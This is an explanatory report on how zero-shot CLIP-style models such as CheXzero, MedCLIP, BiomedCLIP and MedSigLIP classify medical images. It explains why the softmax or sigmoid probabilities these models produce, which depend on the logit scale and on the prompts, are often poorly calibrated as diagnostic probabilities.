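# Zero-shot CLIP-style classifiers in medical imaging: how text prompts set class probabilities and how far those probabilities can be trusted

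## How an image-text model becomes a classifier without labelled images

A contrastive image-text model consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained together on images paired with written descriptions. After training, a user can classify a new image by writing a short text for each class and finding the text that best matches the image. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled images for the task. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021 and which gave "CLIP-style" models their name.

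A conventional X-ray classifier needs thousands of images that experts have labelled disease by disease, and it can only output the diseases on their list. Radiologists write reports on images as part of their ordinary work, so hospitals already hold large stores of image-text pairs. A zero-shot classifier can learn from these pairs instead, and its list of diseases isn't fixed in advance. It also gives each class a number between 0 and 1. A doctor who sees 0.88 next to "pneumonia" will probably take it to mean that 88 in 100 such cases are pneumonia, but the training procedure doesn't guarantee this.

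### Training on matched pairs

The method started in medicine with ConVIRT, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text*. They trained one model on about 217,000 image-text pairs from MIMIC-CXR, a public database of chest X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital, and another on 48,000 pairs of bone images and reports from Rhode Island. They used the trained models for image search and as a starting point for ordinary classifiers, which still needed labels. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained what they described as a simplified ConVIRT on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The resulting model, CLIP, could classify images without any labels. On ImageNet, a standard test set of everyday photographs, it reached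 76.2% accuracy, matching a well-known conventional network trained on 1.28 million labelled images.

Both models have an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which turns a piece of text into an embedding with the same number of entries. The software scales every embedding to length 1 so that only its direction matters. It then compares two embeddings by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The sum, called the cosine similarity, is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions.

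Each training batch contains N chest X-rays and their N reports. The encoders produce an embedding for each image and each report, and the software computes the similarity of every image to every report. This gives an N × N table with one row per image and one column per report. The true pairs lie on the diagonal, and the other N² - N cells hold mismatches. The software multiplies every similarity by a learned number, the logit scale, and applies the softmax, a function that turns each row into positive numbers summing to 1. The penalty for a row is minus the natural logarithm of the number in the true report's cell. If that number is 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11, and if it is 0.1, the penalty is about 2.30. The software repeats the calculation down the columns, comparing each report with all the images, and the training algorithm adjusts both encoders to reduce the average penalty. Over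 many batches, the embeddings of matching images and reports end up close together and those of mismatched ones further apart.

CLIP used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each table had more than a billion cells. A chest X-ray model discussed below used batches of 64 pairs, which gives 4,096 cells. Radford and colleagues made the logit scale a learned parameter but capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable.

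The numbers in a row therefore estimate which of the N reports came with this image, not how likely the patient is to have a disease. For example, two patients in a batch may both have pneumonia, with chest X-ray reports that would fit either image, but the procedure still penalises the model for placing the first patient's X-ray near the second patient's report. *MedCLIP* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls these cases false negatives and replaces the all-or-nothing target with a graded one. Software extracts the medical findings from each text, compares them with the findings recorded for each image, and sets the target for every cell according to the overlap. Two pneumonia patients then count as a partial or full match. The target still describes how well a text fits an image relative to the other texts in the batch, so it does not provide a disease probability.

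### One chest X-ray, three class prompts

Suppose a hospital wants to classify an X-ray as pneumonia, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) or normal. The steps below use made-up similarities.

1. Someone writes a class prompt for each option: "a chest X-ray showing pneumonia", "a chest X-ray showing pleural effusion" and "a normal chest X-ray".
2. The text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding. The software can store these three embeddings and reuse them for every later patient.
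3. The image encoder turns the X-ray into an embedding.
4. The software computes the cosine similarity between the X-ray and each prompt, say 0.27, 0.25 and 0.22.
5. It multiplies these by the logit scale, here 100, to get logits of 27, 25 and 22, and the softmax turns the logits into roughly 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01.
6. The class with the largest value, pneumonia, is the prediction, and 0.88 is its confidence.

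No step uses a labelled X-ray. A conventional classifier learns weights for each class from labelled examples, but here the prompt's embedding replaces those weights. The hospital can add a fourth disease by writing a fourth prompt.

In the MedCLIP paper, Wang and colleagues tested this approach on COVID-19, although the training data contained no COVID-positive images. They based the prompts on a published description of the infection's signs on an X-ray, such as patchy haze in the outer and lower parts of the lungs. Depending on its version, the model correctly classified between 79% and 85% of images in a test set with about equal numbers of COVID and non-COVID images.

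### The medical models and their training data

The original CLIP is of little use for diagnosis, though it can recognise the type of a medical image. *CLIP in medical imaging*, a survey of 224 papers by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), illustrates this ability with chest X-rays, mammograms, knee X-rays and dental X-rays. But CLIP is only about as accurate as guessing when it has to tell diseases apart within one type of image. Wang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 20.2% on 1,000 chest X-rays spread evenly over five conditions, where guessing would get 20% right. CLIP scored 49.9% on a balanced set of pneumonia and normal X-rays.

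So research groups trained medical versions, using quite different data. For chest X-rays the main source is MIMIC-CXR. Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*, built CheXzero by further training CLIP on that database, using only the "impression", the part of a report in which the radiologist sums up. To test for a disease, CheXzero compares a prompt that asserts the finding with one that denies it. MedCLIP also trains on MIMIC-CXR, and adds CheXpert, a Stanford collection that had labels for 14 observations but no public reports, so it uses the labels in place of the missing text. MedCLIP's best accuracy on the five-condition CheXpert test was 59%, but calling this "zero-shot" stretches the term, because its training had included labels for those same conditions.

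Scientific papers supply far more image-text pairs than any hospital. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *BiomedCLIP*, collected over 15 million figures and captions from 4.4 million articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. The figures include X-rays, CT, MRI and microscope images, as well as many charts and tables. However, captions are written for a different purpose than clinical reports. When the BiomedCLIP team used their model to find published images resembling 980 hospital X-rays and scans, it recovered the finding of an enlarged heart less often than plain CLIP did. They suspect that captions leave out conditions a radiologist would list.

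In pathology, where the images show tissue under a microscope, the text has come from sources such as social media and teaching videos. *Leveraging medical Twitter to build a visual-language foundation model for pathology* introduced PLIP, trained on images and descriptions that pathologists had posted online. Stanford Medicine reports that pathologists used Twitter heavily enough to settle on 32 hashtags for their subspecialties. For *Quilt-1M*, Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2023) took 1,087 hours of teaching videos from YouTube, transcribed the narration with speech recognition, used a language model to correct the medical terms, and matched the sentences to the frames on screen. They added pairs from Twitter, research papers and the wider web, then fine-tuned CLIP on the combined data to produce QuiltNet. *Effortless Vision-Language Model Specialization in Histopathology without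 Annotation* (2025) used a cleaned version of the same collection, from which another group had removed poor images and frames showing the narrator or overlaid text, leaving less than a quarter of the pairs.

CT-CLIP extends the method to three dimensions. Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography*, trained it on whole chest CT scans from one hospital in Istanbul. They machine-translated the reports from Turkish, and bilingual medical students corrected the translations. The team writes that the model does not yet detect abnormalities well enough for clinical use. Google's MedSigLIP is the last of the models that recur in this report. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes it as a 400-million-parameter medical image encoder based on the general-purpose model SigLIP. SigLIP is trained to score each image-text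 pair separately as a match or a mismatch, without CLIP's softmax across the batch, and this difference matters for the probabilities.

| Model | Images | Training data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXzero | Chest X-rays | MIMIC-CXR: 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations, with report impressions | Tiu and colleagues |
| MedCLIP | Chest X-rays | MIMIC-CXR images and reports; 223,415 CheXpert images with labels | Wang and colleagues |
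| BiomedCLIP | Many types | 15.3 million figures and captions from scientific papers | Zhang and colleagues |
| PLIP | Pathology | 208,414 images with descriptions, from medical Twitter | *Leveraging medical Twitter to build a visual-language foundation model for pathology* |
| QuiltNet | Pathology | About 1 million pairs, four-fifths of them from YouTube | Ikezogwo and colleagues |
| CT-CLIP | 3D chest CT | CT-RATE: 25,692 scans of 21,304 patients, with reports (20,000 patients for training) | Hamamci and colleagues |
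| MedSigLIP | Medical images | SigLIP, adapted to medicine | *MedGemma Technical Report* |

Some of these models have dated faster than others. MedSigLIP and BiomedCLIP were still in use as zero-shot classifiers in September 2026, when *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) compared them with DermLIP, a newer dermatology model, on four collections of skin images. All three models did poorly, scoring between 24% and 32% on three of the collections and between 46% and 55% on the fourth. CT-CLIP appeared in a journal only in February 2026. *Language-Guided Segmentation of Medical Images*, a review from July 2026, already describes PLIP as an "early" model.

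CONCH, one of the newer pathology models, learned from more than 1.17 million image-caption pairs. *Machine learning methods for histopathological image analysis* explains that its training combines the matching task with writing captions for images. In *Unifying Biomedical Vision-Language Expertise*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained MMKD-CLIP on 2.9 million pairs and then on the embeddings that nine older models, including MedCLIP, BiomedCLIP, PLIP and QuiltNet, produced for those pairs. Across 38 zero-shot test sets, MMKD-CLIP ranked patients best in seven of nine image types. Its lead over the runner-up was often slight. It was about a quarter of a percentage point for two kinds of eye image and a little over three points for X-rays.

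### Ranking, choosing and stating a probability

Most of the best-known results for these models concern ranking, usually measured by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means that every patient with the disease scores above every patient without it. Accuracy is the share of images for which the predicted class is right. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct.

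A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others. Suppose a model assigns pneumonia probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98 to two patients who have the disease, and 0.97 and 0.96 to two who don't. Its ranking is perfect, with an AUC of 1.0. But at a threshold of 0.5, its accuracy is only 50%, because it classifies both healthy patients as having pneumonia. Its probabilities are also too high, averaging 0.975 in a group where half have the disease. Conversely, if 20% of patients have a disease, a model that outputs 0.20 for everyone is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish between any two patients.

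Moving the cut-off to 0.975 would repair the accuracy in the first example, but someone has to know to choose that value. For CheXzero, instead of using 0.5, Tiu and colleagues searched for the best cut-off for each disease on a separate set of CheXpert images that radiologists had labelled. They list this reliance on labels among the study's limitations. The model could rank images without being trained on labels for individual diseases, but turning its scores into yes-or-no decisions required labels. The published AUC does not show whether the same cut-offs would work at another hospital.

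A ranking is enough for some purposes, such as when a radiology department wants to read the most suspicious X-rays first. Most clinical decisions, however, compare a risk with a threshold. If a doctor orders a CT scan whenever the chance of a serious finding exceeds 10%, a patient at 30% should get one and a patient at 4% should not, but a correct ranking shows only that the first patient is at higher risk. A doctor who wants to combine the image with symptoms and blood tests also needs an accurate starting probability. An inflated probability can cause harm by itself, for instance if 0.97 next to "normal" discourages a second look.

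### Measuring the gap

*Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (Levine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard tools for measuring CLIP's calibration. It defines confidence as the largest softmax value for an image. A model is overconfident where its confidence is higher than its accuracy and underconfident where its confidence is lower. A single prediction is either right or wrong, so accuracy has to be measured over a group of predictions. The usual method sorts predictions by confidence into bins, often ten of equal width, and computes the average confidence and the accuracy in each.

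A reliability diagram plots these results, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. Bins below the diagonal show overconfidence, and bins above it show underconfidence.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m, |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in that bin, n is the total number of predictions, acc(Bₘ) is the share of the bin's predictions that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. The sum runs over all bins, and its ideal value is zero.

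Ten invented predictions from a three-class model, in two bins, show the arithmetic:

| Bin | Confidences | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.42, 0.44, 0.46, 0.48 | 0.45 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.80, 0.86, 0.90, 0.92, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.90 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

The lower bin holds four of the ten predictions and contributes 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. The upper bin holds six and contributes 0.6 × 0.233 = 0.14. The ECE is the sum, 0.16, or 16%. The model is slightly underconfident in the lower bin and clearly overconfident in the upper one. Comparing average confidence (0.72) with overall accuracy (0.60) would understate the problem, giving a difference of only 0.12, because the underconfidence in one bin offsets part of the overconfidence in the other. The ECE avoids this by taking the absolute value of each bin's gap before adding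 them.

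## From similarity scores to class probabilities

Before anyone can compute an expected calibration error, the classifier has to turn its similarity scores into probabilities, using the softmax formula:

p_k = exp(s·cos_k) / Σ_j exp(s·cos_j)

Here p_k is the probability for class k, cos_k is the cosine similarity between the image and that class's prompt, and s is the logit scale. The product s·cos_k is the logit. The exponential function, exp, makes every value positive, and each increase of 1 in the logit multiplies the value by about 2.72. The denominator sums these values over all the prompts, so the probabilities sum to 1. Many papers divide the cosines by a "temperature" instead of multiplying them by a scale. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026), for example, divides by 0.01, which is the same as setting s to 100.

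### The logit scale sets the confidence

Suppose an X-ray has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the pneumonia prompt and 0.28 with the pleural effusion prompt. The probabilities then depend on s:

| Logit scale s | Logits | Pneumonia | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 and 0.28 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 14.3 | 4.29 and 4.00 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 15 and 14 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 30 and 28 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
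| 200 | 60 and 56 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The X-ray, the prompts and the embeddings are the same in every row. A doctor would take 0.505 as inconclusive but would probably stop looking for alternatives after seeing 0.98.

Pneumonia has the highest probability in every row, so the accuracy is the same too. A research group could therefore report excellent accuracy while using a scale that makes every probability wrong.

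The AUC is only slightly more informative. Changing s can change the order of the patients only when there are three or more classes. Suppose patient A has cosines of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.28 for pneumonia, effusion and normal, and patient B has 0.30, 0.29 and 0.20. B has the higher pneumonia probability at s = 1 (0.345 against 0.338), but A has the higher one at s = 100 (0.79 against 0.73), because the large scale makes B's close second-highest class matter more than its distant third.

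The ratio of two class probabilities is exp(s × (cos₁ − cos₂)), so for a given s it depends only on the gap between the two cosines. At s = 100, a gap of 0.01 gives odds of 2.7 to 1, 0.02 gives 7.4 to 1, and 0.05 gives 148 to 1. Small changes in similarity can produce large changes in confidence. If the effusion cosine in the example rose from 0.28 to 0.29, the pneumonia probability would fall from 0.88 to 0.73.

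### The list of classes changes the answer

The denominator covers only the prompts included. Suppose the hospital adds a third prompt, "a chest X-ray showing a lung infection", which means nearly the same as the pneumonia prompt and has a cosine of 0.295 with the image. At s = 100, the probability of pneumonia drops from 0.88 to 0.57, although there is no new information about the patient. Lung infection gets 0.35 and effusion 0.08.

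The odds of pneumonia against effusion are still 7.4 to 1, because the third prompt lowers both probabilities by the same proportion. The two infection prompts now have a combined probability of 0.92, so the hospital has raised the probability of an infection just by adding a second prompt for it. This matters in practice because developers do use several prompts for one class. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report*, Google used one or more prompts for each class when it tested MedSigLIP.

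In the extreme case of a list with a single prompt, the numerator and denominator are identical, so the probability is 1 for every image, even one unrelated to the prompt.

Diseases missing from the list cause a more serious problem. Suppose a patient has a collapsed lung, but the hospital uses only prompts for pneumonia and effusion. Neither fits well, and the cosines are 0.21 and 0.19. The gap is 0.02, as before, so the software again outputs 0.88 for pneumonia. Both cosines are much lower than in the first example, which might have warned the doctor, but the softmax discards that information.

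*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) tested how a range of image classifiers and object detectors handle objects missing from their list of classes. The models frequently assigned these objects to one of the listed classes. Making the list longer didn't solve the problem, and it made the models worse at their original task.

### What the softmax estimates

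The training loss determines what these numbers mean in the ideal case. CLIP's loss is a two-way version of InfoNCE. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced InfoNCE for learning from speech, images and text, and derived the scores that minimise it. Applied to X-rays and radiology reports, the argument goes as follows.

1. Take one X-ray and N reports. One report belongs to the X-ray, and the other N − 1 come at random from the whole collection. Before anyone reads them, each report is equally likely to be the true one.
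2. Write p(text | image) for the probability that a radiologist would write a given text about this image, and p(text) for the probability of that text across all images. If report j is the true one, the probability of seeing this set of reports is p(text_j | image) multiplied by p(text) for each of the others.
3. By Bayes' rule, the probability that report j is the true one is this product divided by the sum of the N corresponding products.
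4. Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by p(text) for all N reports leaves r_j / Σ_k r_k, where r is the ratio p(text | image) / p(text).
5. The average penalty is lowest when the model outputs exactly these probabilities. The model's own output has the form exp(logit_j) / Σ_k exp(logit_k), so the two agree when exp(logit) is proportional to r.

Taking logarithms gives the result:

s·cos = log [ p(text | image) / p(text) ] + constant

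The logit therefore measures how much more likely a text becomes once the image is known. If a radiologist is eight times as likely to write a given sentence about this X-ray as about a random one, the ratio is 8. Van den Oord and colleagues note that the best score does not depend on N, so in theory models trained on batches of 64 and of 32,768 should learn the same logits, up to the constant. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) gives the same result for CLIP's own loss.

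Some of the other N − 1 reports will fit the image by chance, because they are drawn at random from the collection. The derivation doesn't assume that they are wrong for the image, and the ratio already accounts for these chance matches. However, the result does not apply to MedCLIP, because its graded targets change the task.

The constant is unknown, so the ratio for a single text can't be calculated from its logit alone. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) proposes adding an "anchor" to the loss, which makes it possible to estimate the ratio itself. CLIP's loss has no anchor, but in a softmax over several class prompts, the constant appears in every logit and cancels out.

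Something more important is also missing from the softmax. By Bayes' rule, p(text | image) / p(text) equals p(image | text) / p(image), and p(image) is the same for every class. So the softmax over class prompts reduces to

p_k = p(image | text_k) / Σ_j p(image | text_j)

This formula is what Bayes' rule gives when every class has the same prior probability, 1/K for K classes. It does not account for how common each disease is.

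For example, suppose that every report names exactly one finding, and that 5% of all reports name pneumonia and 20% name effusion. Among reports on X-rays that look like this patient's, 40% name pneumonia and 20% name effusion. The ratios are 40/5 = 8 and 20/20 = 1, so an ideal model would output 8/9, or 0.89, for pneumonia. But radiologists name pneumonia only twice as often as effusion for such X-rays, so the right answer is 0.67. The model's answer is too high because dividing by p(text) gives more weight to the rarer finding, which here is pneumonia.

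Equal priors also explain the effect of the synonym. Each of the three prompts gets a prior of one third, so a lung infection that appears under two names has a combined prior of two thirds.

Uesaka and colleagues' near-optimal classifier restores the missing information by adding log p(class texts) to each logit, where p(class texts) is the share of all texts that belong to the class. The usual zero-shot procedure omits this term. In the example, adding it multiplies 8 by 0.05 and 1 by 0.20, which gives 0.40 and 0.20, and hence the correct probability of 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20) = 0.67.

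A hospital could add the term using its own disease frequencies, but this works only if the rest of each logit is correct. *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* (2026) reports that CLIP gives some classes too little probability because of how they are named, for example when an aircraft variant's name omits the manufacturer. This bias shifts the class's logit by a fixed amount, as a difference in class frequency does, and the text alone isn't enough to distinguish them. If CLIP-style models treat some disease names the same way, adding the frequency term would not remove the bias.

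### Where the derivation fails

The result applies to a perfectly trained model. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, checked it in a toy setting where they could calculate the true ratios. They generated artificial "images" from 8 or 16 overlapping clusters, gave each cluster a label in place of a caption, and trained small networks on the pairs. With CLIP's loss, the networks recovered the ratios almost perfectly, explaining more than 99% of the variation in all ten versions of the test. This confirms the mathematics, but a test with at most 16 labels is much simpler than training on several hundred thousand radiology reports.

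Uesaka and colleagues derived an upper bound on the harm from imperfect training. If every logit is within Δ of its ideal value, the error adds at most 2Δ to the average classification penalty, which is again minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. At s = 100, an error of 0.01 in a cosine shifts the logit by 1, so even if every cosine is accurate to within 0.01, the bound on the extra penalty is 2. That is too loose to be useful, since giving each of two classes a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of only 0.69.

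The form of the score is another obstacle. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the logit must lie between −s and s, but the ideal logit is minus infinity for a text that would never accompany the image. The number of dimensions in the embeddings is also a limit. Uesaka and colleagues show that with d dimensions, every row of the similarity table is a combination of at most d + 1 basic patterns. Embeddings with 512 dimensions therefore allow at most 513 patterns, while the ideal table for a large set of reports may need many more. The model then has to approximate, and training favors accuracy where it helps match reports to images, which may not be where it helps tell two diseases apart.

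Short prompts are probably the biggest problem for medical use. The ratio in the derivation applies to texts that radiologists write. A real report might describe a hazy area in the right lower lung, mention that pneumonia is likely, note a small effusion and compare the image with last week's. Hardly any report consists only of the sentence "a chest X-ray showing pneumonia", so the true p(text) for that sentence is close to zero. The training data therefore provide almost no information about its ratio, and the model has to extrapolate from longer texts.

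The hospital wants the combined probability of all reports that would diagnose pneumonia. To address this, Uesaka and colleagues treat a class as a set of texts and average their embeddings. Their guarantee requires two conditions. First, for any image, the probabilities of the sets of texts must be in the same proportions as the probabilities of their classes. Second, once the class is known, the exact wording must not depend on the image. They argue that templates such as "a photo of a dog" come close to meeting both conditions because they contain little besides the class name. That argument is plausible for photographs of dogs but weaker for radiology, where the wording depends heavily on the image because radiologists describe where the pneumonia is and how far it has spread.

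Even a model without these faults would estimate what radiologists write, which differs from what patients have because radiologists miss some findings and leave out others that the treating doctor already knows about.

### Where the scale of 100 comes from

No one chose the logit scale to make diagnostic probabilities reliable. Radford and colleagues started it at about 14.3 and capped it at 100. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) reports that every CLIP model in that study had a final scale of exactly 100, so the cap determined the final value, even though papers often describe it as learned.

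The matching task explains why the scale rises. Suppose a batch contains 32,768 texts and the image is equally similar to all the wrong ones. For the true text to get a probability of 0.99, its logit must be about 15 higher than the others. At a scale of 14.3, this requires a cosine gap of 1.05, which is possible only if the wrong texts have negative cosines. At a scale of 100, a gap of 0.15 is enough.

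With only two class prompts, the same gap of 0.15 would give odds of more than 3 million to 1. Such odds might be justified between two complete reports, where dozens of details can show which one belongs to the image, but two short prompts differ in only one or two words. Training fits a single s to all the pairs in its batches, without measuring how often patients with a given gap between "pneumonia" and "pleural effusion" have pneumonia.

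*Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025) proves that if each true pair has a higher similarity than all the mismatched ones, SigLIP's loss keeps falling towards zero as the scale s grows without limit. The paper gives a similar result for CLIP's loss. Real data contain pairs that nobody could match with certainty, such as two normal X-rays with interchangeable reports. When a wrong report has a higher similarity than the right one, a very large scale makes the loss much higher, and this limits s. But a large network can memorise its training pairs, and then training pushes s up again.

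The cosines also adapt to the scale during training. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) compared models trained at fixed scales of about 14 and 100 and found smaller gaps between the cosines of matching and mismatched pairs at the larger scale. A gap of 0.02 therefore doesn't mean the same thing in every model, and a user can't take the scale from one model and apply it to another. Applying the softmax to the unscaled cosines doesn't work either, because it gives nearly equal probabilities, as in the first row of the table above and with MedCLIP.

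The scale also determines which pairs the model learns from, which gives developers a reason to prefer large scales regardless of the probabilities they produce. At s = 100, a mismatched text with a cosine 0.15 below the true one has almost no effect on training, so the model learns mainly from texts that are hard to tell apart. At s = 14, the easy pairs still affect the encoder. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by briefly training an existing CLIP model further at different scales. The model's average accuracy on 12 test sets fell from 61.8% to 57.9% at a scale of about 14 and rose to 62.9% at 100. Every scale tested between 50 and 200 improved on the original model. Across that range, a cosine gap of 0.02 gives probabilities from 0.73 to 0.98, so a developer who picks the scale by accuracy has little reason to prefer one end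 to the other.

Users can still change s after training. Temperature scaling does this by dividing the logits by a number fitted on labelled images, which changes the confidence but not the predicted class.

### SigLIP's separate scores

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, gave SigLIP this formula for its separate match score for each image-text pair:

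q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s·cos + b)))

This function, the sigmoid, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when s·cos + b is zero. The bias, b, is a second learned number. Zhai and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the computing resources needed for training. Each softmax probability depends on the similarities of the whole batch, while the sigmoid can handle each pair separately.

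The bias is there because mismatches vastly outnumber matches. In a batch of 32,768 pairs, only one in 32,768 image-text combinations is a true pair. Zhai and colleagues started s at 10 and b at −10, so an image and a text with a cosine of zero get a value of about 1 in 22,000. The model therefore starts with roughly the right share of matches, and its first training steps don't have to correct a huge overestimate.

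Bangachev and colleagues report a final scale of about 117.8 and a final bias of about −12.9 for one model from the successor series, SigLIP 2. With these values, the output passes 0.5 at a cosine of 0.11. Cosines this low are normal for matching pairs in these models. In eight SigLIP models that the same team tested on ImageNet photographs, matching pairs had an average cosine between 0.095 and 0.138, and mismatched pairs averaged slightly below zero.

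The difference from the softmax is easy to see with two prompts. Suppose an X-ray has a cosine of 0.10 with "pneumonia" and 0.08 with "pleural effusion", and take the SigLIP 2 values for s and b:

| Calculation | Pneumonia | Pleural effusion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid on each prompt | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Softmax over both prompts | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

The sigmoid has advantages over the softmax. Its values don't have to sum to 1, so all of them can be low when the patient's disease isn't on the list, and several can be high when the patient has more than one of the listed diseases. Adding a synonym to the list also leaves the other values unchanged.

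Still, 0.25 doesn't mean that the patient has a 25% chance of pneumonia. Uchiyama and colleagues derive what the sigmoid estimates in the ideal case:

q = p(text | image) / ( p(text | image) + ν·p(text) )

Here ν is the number of random texts for each true one, or 32,767 in a batch of 32,768. So q is the probability that this text is the image's true partner when random texts are 32,767 times as common as true ones. For q to reach 0.5, the text has to be 32,767 times as likely for this image as for images in general. A detailed description of an unusual case can reach that ratio, but a general statement can't. If 5% of all reports diagnose pneumonia, knowing the image can make that diagnosis at most 20 times as likely, because a probability can't exceed 1. Even for an X-ray that certainly shows pneumonia, the ideal output would be 20 / (20 + 32,767), or about 0.0006.

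Since ν and b are known, a user could in principle undo this and recover the ratio from the logit, without the unknown constant that affects CLIP. Multiplying the ratio by p(text) would give a probability for a single text. But in the toy experiment by Uchiyama and colleagues, the sigmoid loss was much less reliable than CLIP's. The estimated ratios explained 9% to 99% of the variation in the true ones, depending on the setting.

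Some researchers apply a sigmoid without a bias. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2025) tests for 18 findings on CT scans with prompts such as "CT scan showing pneumothorax", multiplies each cosine by a scale and applies the sigmoid. Without a bias, every positive cosine gives a value above 0.5. At a scale of 100, a cosine of 0.05 becomes 0.993. The sigmoid doesn't change the order of the patients, so the AUC is unaffected, but 0.5 is no longer a meaningful threshold.

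More often, SigLIP users go back to the softmax. *BiCLIP* (2026) describes this as the typical way to classify with the model, even though SigLIP was trained with the sigmoid. The bias cancels out in the softmax because it is the same for every class. This removes the only learned reference point for whether a text fits the image at all, so the problems with synonyms and missing diseases return. The probabilities may also be harder to correct afterwards. *Language as a Label* (2025), a small study of photographs of people's postures, found that a single fitted temperature brought the confidence of CLIP-type models closer to their accuracy but helped SigLIP less. The study attributes this to SigLIP not being trained to score classes against each other. It is unclear whether this also holds for medical images.

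MedSigLIP has the same mismatch. Google's sample code for the model compares skin photographs with four prompts describing an arm or a leg with or without a rash. It applies a softmax and prints each result as a percentage followed by the words "that image is" and the prompt. A photograph of a rash on someone's face would also get four percentages that add up to 100. In the same documentation, Google calls the model's output a "similarity score" and warns developers not to base diagnoses directly on it without adapting and validating the model for their own use.

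## Yes-or-no prompts for findings that can occur together

A chest X-ray often shows several findings at once. For example, fluid around a lung (pleural effusion) can press on the lung and cause part of it to collapse (atelectasis). A softmax over a list of diseases can't give both findings a high probability, because its values have to sum to 1. If the X-ray matches the prompts for pleural effusion and atelectasis equally well, neither can score above 0.5, however obvious both are. If their cosine similarities differ by 0.02, as in the earlier examples, the weaker match would score only 0.12, and a doctor could easily dismiss it.

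### A separate comparison for each finding

CheXzero avoids this problem because Tiu and colleagues compare each positive prompt, such as "atelectasis", only with its own negative prompt, "no atelectasis". With made-up similarities, the procedure runs like this:

1. The software computes the logits for the two prompts in the usual way. Cosines of 0.27 and 0.25 and a logit scale of 100 give 27 and 25.
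2. It applies the softmax to these two logits alone, which gives 0.88 and 0.12.
3. It keeps the positive prompt's share, 0.88, as the score for atelectasis.

The software then repeats the steps with "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion", and does the same for each remaining finding on the list. One X-ray can now score 0.88 for both findings, or 0.05 for all of them, and adding a finding to the list doesn't change the other scores.

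With only two options, the softmax simplifies. Write z₊ for the positive prompt's logit and z₋ for the negative prompt's. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(z₊) gives

p = exp(z₊) / (exp(z₊) + exp(z₋)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₊ − z₋)))

This is the logistic function, the same S-shaped curve that SigLIP uses, applied to the difference between the two logits. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. SigLIP compares each logit with a fixed bias, while this method compares the positive prompt's logit with the negative prompt's, which varies from image to image.

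The score also reflects the softmax's equal priors of one half for each prompt. If 5% of the hospital's patients have atelectasis, a score of 0.80 from an ideal model corresponds to a true probability of 0.17.

### CheXzero against radiologists

Tiu and colleagues tested CheXzero on 500 CheXpert X-rays that three radiologists had also read. Besides the AUC, they used two measures of yes-or-no decisions. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the decisions and the true labels, so guessing scores about 0 and perfect decisions score 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive decisions that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the model finds).

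| Finding | AUC, CheXzero | F1, CheXzero | F1, radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.816 | 0.646 | 0.692 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.906 | 0.743 | 0.678 |
| Consolidation | 0.892 | 0.333 | 0.385 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.897 | 0.602 | 0.583 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.932 | 0.704 | 0.737 |
| Average | 0.889 | 0.606 | 0.619 |

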